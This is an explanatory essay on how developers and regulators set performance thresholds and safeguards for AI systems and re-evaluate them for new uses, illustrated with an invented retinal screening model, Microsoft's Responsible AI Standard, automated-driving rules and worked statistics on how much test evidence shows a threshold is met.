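# Setting performance thresholds and safeguards for AI systems, and re-evaluating the systems for new uses

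## What thresholds, safeguards and contexts of use are

A performance threshold is the minimum measured performance, or the maximum error rate, that an AI system must meet for its developer to release it or keep it in use. A safeguard is anything that prevents an error or misuse, or limits the resulting harm, such as a human check or a fallback procedure. A context of use is the task, people, place, equipment and workflow in which the system operates. Thresholds and safeguards apply to a particular context, and a threshold that suits one context can be badly wrong for another.

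Take an invented example. A model reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and refers patients who appear to have diabetic eye disease. Its developers built it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Later they offer it to a community screening programme where 2% do. (The lower figure is realistic: *Towards implementation of AI in New Zealand national diabetic screening program* puts the sight-threatening form of the disease below 5%.)

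By the time the community programme becomes interested in the model, it has already been through part of what engineers call its lifecycle. The assessment template that Microsoft (2022) gives its product teams lists the stages as planning and analysis, design, development, testing, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the retinal model, this means deciding whom it should serve, collecting photographs and training the model on them, testing it on photographs that were not used in training, putting it into use, maintaining it and eventually switching it off.

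The model can miss a patient who has the disease (a false negative) or refer one who does not (a false positive). To count these errors, testers need an independent way to establish who has the disease, perhaps a panel of specialists grading the same photographs. Researchers used to call this the gold standard. As *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains, many now prefer "reference standard", because the panel can be wrong too.

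Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Suppose testers in the clinic measure both at 90%. What these figures mean for patients depends on prevalence, the share of people examined who have the disease.

| Per 1,000 people examined | Specialist clinic | Community programme |
|---|---|---|
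| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, referred | 180 | 18 |
| Of these, missed | 20 | 2 |
| People without the disease but referred | 80 | 98 |
| All referrals | 260 | 116 |
| Share of referrals who have the disease | 69% | 16% |

The model is the same in both columns, but roughly seven in ten referrals are right in the clinic and about one in six in the community. Real retinal images show the same pattern. For a disease of premature infants, *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* uses a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 85.9%. With those values, a positive result is right 63.1% of the time at a prevalence of 20%, and 26.5% at a prevalence of 5%.

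The table assumes, in the model's favor, that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in both places. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two measures as stable for practical purposes, but notes that differences in the population or the study design can shift them.

Prevalence is only one part of the context. Suppose that in the clinic a trained photographer uses a table-mounted camera, and a specialist sees referred patients the same afternoon. In the community, a nurse uses a portable camera, and referred patients wait weeks and then travel to a hospital. A false alarm in the clinic wastes a few minutes, but in the community it causes a good deal of worry. A missed case also matters more in the community, where the model may be the only check the patient gets that year.

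Developers try to specify some of this in writing. The intended use is the purpose and conditions they say the system is meant for. In Microsoft's template, it covers who will use the system, for what task, and where. The operating conditions are the stated ranges within which developers expect the system to work, such as how sharp a photograph must be.

### Four things called "threshold"

People in this field use "threshold" for at least four different things, and confusing them causes real trouble.

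The retinal model produces a score, say from 0 to 1, and its developers choose the decision cut-off, the score above which it refers the patient. Disease comes in gradations, as Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) point out in *Likelihood ratios*, and a cut-off reduces them to two results, positive and negative. Lowering the cut-off catches more cases but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes this trade-off. Suppose the model has 90% sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off of 0.5, and that lowering it to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 80%. Per 1,000 clinic patients, the model now misses 10 people with the disease instead of 20, and sends 160 people without it to the specialist instead of 80.

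Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes how testers found that the image generator MAI-Image-1 could depict children whom the user had not explicitly asked for. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might do this, for example. The team adjusted what the company calls a "sensitivity threshold" (a decision cut-off, in the terms used here) and accepted that the system would block some harmless images.

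A performance threshold is a pass mark for the whole system. The clinic's developers might require sensitivity and specificity of at least 85% each before release. The model passes with a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches more disease, but the model then fails because its specificity drops to 80%.

Once the model is in daily use, nobody knows straight away which patients truly had the disease, so staff monitor a quantity they can count immediately, such as the percentage of patients referred. An alarm limit is a value of that quantity that triggers investigation, restriction or withdrawal. The clinic expects the model to refer 26% of patients, and might investigate any month in which the figure falls below 20% or rises above 32%. If the community programme used the same limits, its referral rate of about 12% would trigger the alarm in the first month, even though the model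 was working exactly as it did in testing.

Capability thresholds apply to general-purpose models, so the retinal model doesn't need one. They concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, describes them as the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Reaching one is therefore a warning, whereas developers want a system to reach its performance thresholds. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) grades dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical risk, and a high or critical grade leads to further review and stronger protections before deployment.

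### The practice, and one company's version of it

Developers set thresholds and safeguards early, preferably before they have any test results, and keep both in force until they retire the system. A team that sees the score first can always pick a pass mark that the system meets. When someone wants to use the system for something else, they set new criteria for that use and test the system against them, because a pass mark that is reasonable in one setting may be too low in another. For example, 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity may be reasonable in a clinic, but a community service could meet the same mark even if five in six of its referrals were false alarms.

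In June 2022, Microsoft released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, which gives product teams instructions for setting performance thresholds and safeguards and for re-evaluating systems for new uses (Microsoft, 2022). The company has since rewritten the standard, but version 2 sets out the practice clause by clause in 17 goals, most of which have numbered requirements.

Every project starts with an Impact Assessment, which internal reviewers must approve before development begins. To show that a system is fit for its purpose, the team then defines the problem, chooses performance metrics and error types, and sets a performance threshold for each, called "Responsible Release Criteria". The team writes an evaluation plan, carries it out before release and decides how often to repeat it.

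A separate fairness goal has teams document any minimum performance level for all demographic groups, and the largest difference between groups that they will aim to stay within. In the post announcing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) explained that such requirements followed a March 2020 academic study, which found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white ones. A gap that large can exist even when the overall error rate is acceptable. Microsoft concluded from the study that its own pre-release testing had not covered the diversity of people's speech well enough.

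Under Goal RS1, on reliability and safety, the team lists the factors that matter for reliable use, sets an acceptable range for each, and documents an acceptable error rate for the system within those ranges. For the retinal model, the factors might be image sharpness, camera type and whether the patient's pupils are dilated. The team must also identify any intended uses that call for narrower ranges or lower error rates. If the system cannot meet the criteria, Microsoft requires the team to reassess the intended uses and update the documentation.

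Goal RS2 covers the errors that remain. For each predictable failure likely to hurt someone, the team first tries to design it out. If it can't, it builds a fallback and estimates how long people will need to invoke and use it. It also trains the people who oversee the system to resolve the failure. If the predictable failure is blurred photographs, for example, the camera software might ask for a retake, and a human grader might take over if the second photograph is also blurred. For unforeseen failures, the team documents how long it would need to roll back the whole system or turn off a single feature.

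The community programme would fall under RS3.3, the clause on new uses and changed operating ranges. The team has to decide whether the existing system can support the new use as it stands, after more work, or not at all. If it can, the team evaluates the system again, adds the use to the Impact Assessment and publishes updated information for customers. If it cannot, the team must list the use as unsupported.

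RS3.3 refers back to the evaluation plan under RS1, which is based on error rates the team has judged acceptable for the intended uses. On a generous reading, the team must therefore set new thresholds for the community programme, but RS3.3 does not explicitly require this. A hurried team could read it as an instruction to rerun the old test, which the retinal model would pass.

RS3.4 is stricter and applies to Sensitive Uses, Microsoft's term for uses that could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities (including healthcare), cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The retinal model qualifies. If a Sensitive Use adds quality requirements beyond those the system already covers, the team must run an evaluation specific to that use. If the system fails, the Office of Responsible AI, an internal body, reviews the results and decides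 how to proceed. The team then documents "any changes to the Responsible Release Criteria", so the office may relax a criterion after the system has failed to meet it.

RS1, RS2 and RS3 contain no numbers. This is defensible because the same rules have to cover spelling checkers and medical software, and no single error rate would suit both. However, v2 offers teams little guidance on choosing their own numbers beyond advice to interview safety experts and read the relevant literature. It also sets no deadline for writing the criteria, although the order of the clauses puts them before the evaluation.

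The rules for missed criteria are a more serious weakness. For the goals on human oversight and understandable outputs, a team that misses the criteria consults its named reviewers and draws up a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". That wording seems to allow the team to release the system in the meantime. The reviewers are internal, and these clauses give outsiders no part in the decision.

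Internal review can still lead a company to withdraw product features. When Microsoft brought its Azure Face service into line with the Standard in 2022, it retired the features that inferred people's emotional states from their faces. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and doubts about whether such inferences generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. Because this is Microsoft's own account of a case it chose to publicise, it doesn't show how often review has this effect.

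According to its latest transparency report, published on 1 September 2026, Microsoft "re-engineered" the Standard over the preceding year. It had already added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025. The new version has a Developer Chapter and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for cases in which Microsoft deploys another company's AI application. It distinguishes between models, platform services and applications. Core requirements always apply, and scenario requirements are added in particular cases. As an example of this targeted approach, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) mentions the stricter measures for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

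The transparency report describes this structure but does not list the individual requirements, so it is unclear from the report whether RS3.3 and RS3.4 remain in their 2022 wording. Microsoft clearly still evaluates systems for specific uses. Before releasing Copilot Health, a part of its Copilot assistant that answers health questions, Microsoft put it through a Sensitive Use review and had members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians assess it. It then opened the service only to selected US users aged 18 and over, to match the people in its user research. Microsoft also still makes the final judgement itself. Under the Deployer Chapter, its teams document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

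## How good a system must be before it is used

Under Microsoft's Standard, teams set release criteria and choose the numbers themselves. A team can choose a number by weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives, by comparing the system with what it would replace, by deciding how much risk is tolerable, or by setting a minimum level of performance for each group of people the system affects. These methods sometimes give different thresholds for the same system, and each works badly in some cases.

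### Pricing the errors

The retinal model estimates the probability p that a patient has the disease, and the clinic can refer her or send her home. The cost of a false alarm, C_FP, is how much worse it is to refer a healthy patient than to send her home. The cost of a missed case, C_FN, is how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to refer her. These costs need not be in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

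Referring the patient is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The clinic should refer her when referral has the lower expected cost, or when the two are equal:

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms in p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the clinic should refer anyone for whom

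p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is Elkan's cut-off, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the same derivation. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, so the clinic refers even some people who are 95% likely to be healthy. The default cut-off of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

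Setting the cut-off only requires judging how much worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to blindness. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's cut-off is a 10% risk, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

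The ratio can change from case to case within one system. In Elkan's example of a credit card company, refusing a genuine purchase costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the company should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, and a $20 purchase once it reaches about 34%.

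A cut-off tells the clinic when to act on a probability. It doesn't tell the clinic whether the model is good enough to use at all. For that, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of people examined and t the cut-off probability. The term t/(1 − t) is the weight given to each false positive relative to a true positive. At a cut-off of 5% it equals 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive. Net benefit is expressed in true positives per person examined. Vickers and colleagues explain that a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cases per 100 people with no false positives.

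A model should at least do better than the two policies that need no model, referring nobody and referring everybody. The table compares these policies with the retinal model at the two score cut-offs from the earlier example. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At 0.3, it has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The comparison assumes that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm and that the model's sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off are the same in both places.

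| Net benefit per 1,000 people, in detected cases | Specialist clinic | Community programme |
|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Refer everybody | 157.9 | −31.6 |
| Model with score cut-off 0.5 | 175.8 | 12.8 |
| Model with score cut-off 0.3 | 181.6 | 8.7 |

The model beats both simple policies in both places. In the clinic, the better score cut-off is 0.3, but it fails the developers' pass mark of 85% specificity, so the pass mark would make the clinic use the worse cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 finds ten more cases per 1,000 clinic patients and causes 80 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. In the community, where the disease is rarer, the same change finds one more case and causes 98 more false alarms. Any pair of pass marks for sensitivity and specificity implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm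 of a false alarm, and often nobody has chosen that ratio deliberately.

People disagree about how serious one kind of error is relative to another. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. A patient with young children may want any dangerous cancer found at once, whereas an older patient may prefer to avoid an invasive procedure. Vickers and colleagues therefore calculate net benefit over the whole range of reasonable cut-offs and recommend a model only if it does best across that range. In their prostate example, the model does best except at cut-offs below 2 or 3%, where a biopsy for everyone does slightly better, and they consider such low cut-offs hard to justify for prostate biopsy. If reasonable doctors in the retinal clinic put the ratio anywhere between five and 20, however, the calculation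 can't determine which score cut-off to use, so someone has to choose it.

The formula also depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every prediction by ten. The model still ranks patients in the same order, but a man whose real risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. Less extreme miscalibration occurs in practice. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models. One ranked patients better, scoring 0.67 against 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but its probabilities were partly wrong. Net benefit can show which model leads to better decisions, which measures of ranking and calibration can't. When a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, Ling and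 Sheng recommend testing cut-offs on cases whose outcomes are known and choosing the one whose errors do the least total harm, instead of calculating the cut-off from the formula.

### Comparing the system with people

The alternative to an AI system is often people who already do the job. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* proposes that regulators should normally expect AI systems to be at least as accurate and fair as current methods, and should not demand perfection.

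Whether a system is good enough to use can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose drunk or exhausted people do 5% of all driving, at 20 times the crash risk of everyone else. The average risk is then 1.95 times that of a sober, alert driver. An automated car with 1.5 times the alert driver's risk would be 23% safer than the average, but someone who always drives sober and alert would face 50% more risk if she switched to it.

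Regulators of automated driving have mostly chosen a careful human driver as the benchmark. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving. Their central principle is that a system must pose no unreasonable risk to safety and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted from the January draft in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The safety principles under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must also seek a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers.

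The UN rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but part of the package has not yet been formally adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of a draft regulation under its 1958 vehicle agreement. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

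The UN rules don't give a figure for how safe a competent and careful driver is. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the draft relies on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics. This includes a safety management system that the manufacturer must operate. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers would explain how they apply it and allow for national differences. They could compare the system with data on real drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour, and neither approach would be preferred. The UK made a similar proposal in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). This flexibility is understandable, since good driving differs between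 places such as Oslo and Delhi, but it lets each manufacturer define the driver its system is measured against.

An earlier and narrower rule, UN Regulation 157 from 2021, defines the careful driver more precisely. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways under limited conditions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two mathematical models of a driver for three types of motorway event. When another car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid any crash that the modelled driver could avoid, and regulators treat other crashes as unpreventable. The standard is therefore only as demanding as the models. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) investigated how competent and careful the modelled drivers are.

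The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains two human benchmarks for automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Read literally, that means manual driving as it actually happens, including by drunk drivers. But the regulation also has manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the state of the art and, where available, data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore cite the regulation to defend either the lower standard in the definition or a higher one based on competent and careful driving.

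The European Commission gives firmer numbers for particular situations. On urban and rural roads, a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For cars that park themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) drops the comparison with human drivers in these situations. They travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. A no-collision rule is reasonable in a car park, where a vehicle can nearly always stop, but it would be unworkable on a motorway. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria.

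Comparing a system with existing practice works worst where that practice is poor. If the community programme employs graders who catch 85% of cases, the retinal model has a high standard to meet. If nobody screens these patients now, a model that catches 30% is an improvement and would pass. The programme might then put off hiring graders for years because it nominally has a screening service.

### How much risk is tolerable

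Matching the existing service doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable, especially if the developer could reduce it cheaply. Older safety-critical industries have two well-known rules for deciding how much risk to accept.

French railway engineers require a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. The European Commission's definition of unreasonable risk makes the same kind of comparison, and a footnote to its 2022 regulation suggests a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driven ten hours a day, would take about two years and nine months to reach ten million hours. Proving such a low rate therefore takes a great deal of driving. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the measure leads to no unreasonable risk.

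Requiring a system to be safer overall can hide increased harm to one group. Suppose automated taxis in a city save 30 passengers a year but kill ten more pedestrians than human drivers did. Total deaths fall by 20, so the taxis meet the requirement, although pedestrians are worse off and never agreed to the trade. The European Commission requires that a vehicle's emergency behaviour not give the lives of people outside it lower priority than those of people inside. This rule is sensible for the moment before a crash, but it does not oblige the manufacturer to show that pedestrian deaths have not risen.

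British safety law requires an operator to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, the operator must add protections until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. The retinal model leaves 884 of every 1,000 people in the community programme unreferred, and two of those 884 have the disease. If a human grader can check a photograph for £5, checking all 884 costs £4,420 and might save the sight of two people. That cost is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the programme should probably pay it. A full specialist examination at £100 each would cost £88,400, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

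Under ALARP, a developer cannot justify leaving out a cheap protection by showing that its system matches a mediocre service. The rule is weaker when a risk is serious and every protection is expensive, because on its own it would allow the risk to remain. British regulators therefore also set a ceiling above which they will not normally accept a risk, whatever it would cost to reduce. ALARP also relies on cost estimates from the operator, who has an incentive to estimate high.

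### A minimum for every group

A system can pass under any of these methods and still work badly for some of the people it serves. Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 200 patients with eye disease also have cataracts, which cloud the photographs. The model catches 171 of the other 180 (95%) but only 9 of the 20 with cataracts (45%). Its overall sensitivity is 90%, above the pass mark of 85%. A rule that sensitivity must reach 85% in every group would prevent the release.

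Google writes that greater accuracy for the population as a whole may not justify using a system if it performs significantly worse than existing methods for certain subgroups. It adds that people may see a system that performs consistently across groups as less risky than one that is more accurate overall but uneven.

Microsoft's fairness goal sets a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum gap between groups. The minimum seems more important, because a team can close the gap without helping anyone, by making the system worse for the people it serves well.

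But a fixed minimum can harm the group it is meant to protect. Human graders may also struggle with cloudy photographs. If they catch only 7 of the 20 cataract patients, two more of them will go undiagnosed when the model is withdrawn. Google's version of the rule avoids this because it compares each group's results with what that group gets now. But under that version, the clinic would still miss 11 of its 20 cataract patients. A better option for this clinic than either rule is to use the model for people with clear eyes and send anyone with a cataract straight to a specialist.

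Group minimums are also hard to apply. Someone has to choose the groups, and results for small groups are unreliable. With 20 patients, a measured rate of 45% could easily reflect a true rate of 60%. Developers may not know who belongs to each group. Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* points out that they may need to infer people's race to check for racial bias, and that some privacy and discrimination laws make this difficult.

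### The cost of not using AI

High thresholds delay the use of AI systems, and that delay can hurt people too. Google made this argument in its 2019 paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. People also make mistakes, and in some settings an imperfect AI system is safer than the alternatives. Whoever sets a benchmark should therefore consider what people lose by going without the system.

Google therefore argues that thresholds should vary with context. Accuracy below human levels may be acceptable where errors do little damage, or where people cannot finish the work in time. In other situations, accepting lower accuracy may be unethical, and a system should have to show a significant improvement before it is used. In its later recommendations, Google suggests that a less accurate system might help triage medical screening in a crisis, when there are too few qualified people. It also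 suggests that self-driving cars might have to be far safer than human drivers, because plenty of people can drive. That would be a higher standard than the UN's, which requires a car only to match a careful driver.

The loss from waiting depends almost entirely on what patients would get in the meantime. Suppose the community programme could use the retinal model now, at 90% sensitivity, or wait a year for a version with 95%. If 20 of the 1,000 people screened each year have the disease, the current model finds 18 of them and the better one finds 19. If nobody screens these patients today, waiting leaves 18 people undiagnosed whom the current model would have found, and the better model needs 18 years to make up for them. If graders already find 17 of the 20, waiting loses one diagnosis, and the better model makes up for it in a year. (Both calculations ignore the chance of finding the same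 patients later.) An appeal to opportunity cost is hard to assess unless the person making it says what patients would get otherwise.

The main objection is that the people harmed by a system's errors may not be the people who benefit from it. The screening programme saves on graders' wages, but patients with false alarms lose a day's pay travelling to the hospital. Similarly, pedestrians bear part of the risk of an automated taxi that benefits its passengers. Net benefit doesn't show this either, because it adds up gains and losses without recording whose they are. Google also gains when customers can adopt AI sooner, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a good reason for someone else to calculate the benefits and harms.

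Google's argument is strongest when the people who bear the errors would otherwise go without help. This is true of community patients who have no screening. The model will miss some of them, but each has a better chance of a diagnosis than before. A regulator could fairly demand more on behalf of pedestrians, who are not in that position.

Google also suggests that people hold machines to a higher standard partly because they forgive human mistakes more readily. A better reason for some of the difference is that a model used in 20 clinics makes the same mistakes in all of them, while 20 human graders have different weaknesses and may notice what a colleague misses.

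### Who chooses the number under EU law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that make or inform certain medical and hiring decisions, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

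As with Microsoft's Standard, no single figure would suit everything the law covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) makes the same point about horizontal standards, the technical standards that cover AI in every sector. It notes that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. The risk also depends on the setting in which a model is used. When a system predicts equipment failures, for instance, much of the risk depends on how operators interpret its warnings and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it.

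Bisconti and Galisai propose that horizontal standards specify how providers manage risk, run tests and document the results, while sector standards set the numerical thresholds. A standard for clinical software might set a minimum sensitivity and specificity over a stated range of prevalence, and require good calibration in each demographic group. A rail standard could use the same tests with different limits. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, so whoever sets a sector's thresholds has considerable power.

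Where no sector standard sets a numerical threshold, the provider declares what the system is for, analyses the risks, picks a threshold and justifies it. Depending on the product, an outside assessor may then review that choice, or the provider may assess itself. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, standards could require a gradual release with close monitoring. They also warn that a sector's regulator and the AI regulator may each assume that the other is checking.

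That leaves the buyer to set the threshold. Google argues that deployers should assess a system's risks because only they know the context. This position suits Google's interests as a supplier of AI, but it has some merit. The manufacturer can measure the retinal model's sensitivity, while the community programme knows how long referred patients wait and whether anyone else will examine their eyes that year. The programme can therefore make a higher threshold a condition of purchase, if it has the staff and money to test whether the model meets it.

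## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met

A buyer who demands 85% sensitivity has to decide how much evidence would show that a model meets it. Suppose the retinal model is tested on photographs from 20 patients with the disease and flags 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity, the share it would catch among all the patients with the disease it might be used on, may differ because the test covers only a sample of them. Even if the true figure were 72%, the model would flag at least 18 of 20 patients in about one test in 20.

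The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for this result is 72%, which means that a model with any lower sensitivity would get 18 or more hits less than 5% of the time. A sensible rule is that the bound must be above the threshold. By that rule, this result does not yet show that the model meets an 85% threshold.

The arithmetic is simplest when a system never fails in testing. If it fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves open:

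(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes 100 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, and one that passes 3,000 could still have a rate of up to 0.1%. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

When there are some failures, testers can use the normal approximation. If s is the observed sensitivity and n the number of patients with the disease,

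lower bound = s − 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If the observed sensitivity is 90% and its lower bound must be at least 85%, the test needs at least 1.645² × 0.09 / 0.05², or about 98, people with the disease. One in five clinic patients has the disease, so testers must examine about 490 patients there, or about 4,900 people in the community programme. Specificity is easier to show because the other 392 clinic patients do not have the disease. An observed specificity of 90% among them has a lower bound of 87.5%.

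Ninety-eight patients is an optimistic figure. It is enough only if the observed sensitivity is at least 90%, and a model whose true sensitivity is 90% will score lower than that about half the time. Developers who want such a model to have an 80% chance of passing need roughly 223 patients with the disease, or 1,115 clinic patients in all. The margin over the threshold affects the sample size even more. If the observed sensitivity is 87%, developers need about 770 patients with the disease to show that the true figure exceeds 85%, and a study that large can cost more than improving the system.

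### Why the threshold comes first

Fixing the pass mark in advance stops a team from choosing one to suit its results, but the team can still adjust other things, such as how many versions it tests. Suppose ten versions of the retinal model all have a true sensitivity of exactly 85%. The team tests each on fresh patients and releases any version whose lower confidence bound is above 85%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

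Testers can get the same effect with a single version by checking the bound after every batch of patients and stopping as soon as it meets the threshold. They can also exclude photographs as too blurred after learning which ones the model got wrong, or adjust the decision cut-off until it fits the test patients. A useful test plan therefore fixes the sample size, exclusions, cut-off and stopping rule along with the threshold. A team can make ten attempts if it requires stronger evidence for each one. Allowing a 0.5% chance of a lucky pass on each attempt keeps the total chance at or below 5%.

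Sometimes a team discovers during testing that its threshold was a mistake, perhaps because the specialists who graded the photographs were wrong about many of them. The team should then change the threshold and test the system against the new one on patients whose results it hasn't seen.

### Harms too rare to count

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Automated cars would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

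One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that it is lower at all takes around 5 billion miles, even without accounting for statistical power.

Showing that a system meets the European Commission's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours also takes a long time, because it requires about 30 million hours without a death. The fleet of 1,000 vehicles from the earlier example, each driven ten hours a day, would need more than eight years, and its manufacturer would presumably have replaced the software many times by then.

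### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company compares its vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals use a Poisson calculation, which is standard for counts of rare events, and assume the human rate is known exactly.

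| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These reductions are large, and chance doesn't explain them. Pedestrians seem to benefit too. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, which is relevant to the earlier worry about taxis that protect passengers by putting other people at greater risk.

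The record is much less informative about deaths alone. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, which gives it enough events to compare. The combined figure is a reasonable substitute for deaths alone if the cars reduce deaths and serious injuries about equally, but the data can't yet confirm that.

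Results for single cities need the same care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with up to 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there. In Los Angeles, Waymo had none in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there, although it had no reported crashes.

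Most of the criticism concerns the human baseline, which covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. As Waymo argues, this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the status quo, but it doesn't show that the cars match the competent and careful driver in the new UN rules. In other work, Waymo has compared its system with a model of an alert, sober driver. It explains that comparing its crash rate with that of real drivers like this is difficult because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

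Police records also miss many human crashes. For the injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit the cities where it operates and has no simple confidence interval. Even without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for the other two outcomes, which probably understates its advantage. On the other hand, it needs a police report to place a crash in the most serious category, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. That category has only three crashes, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably.

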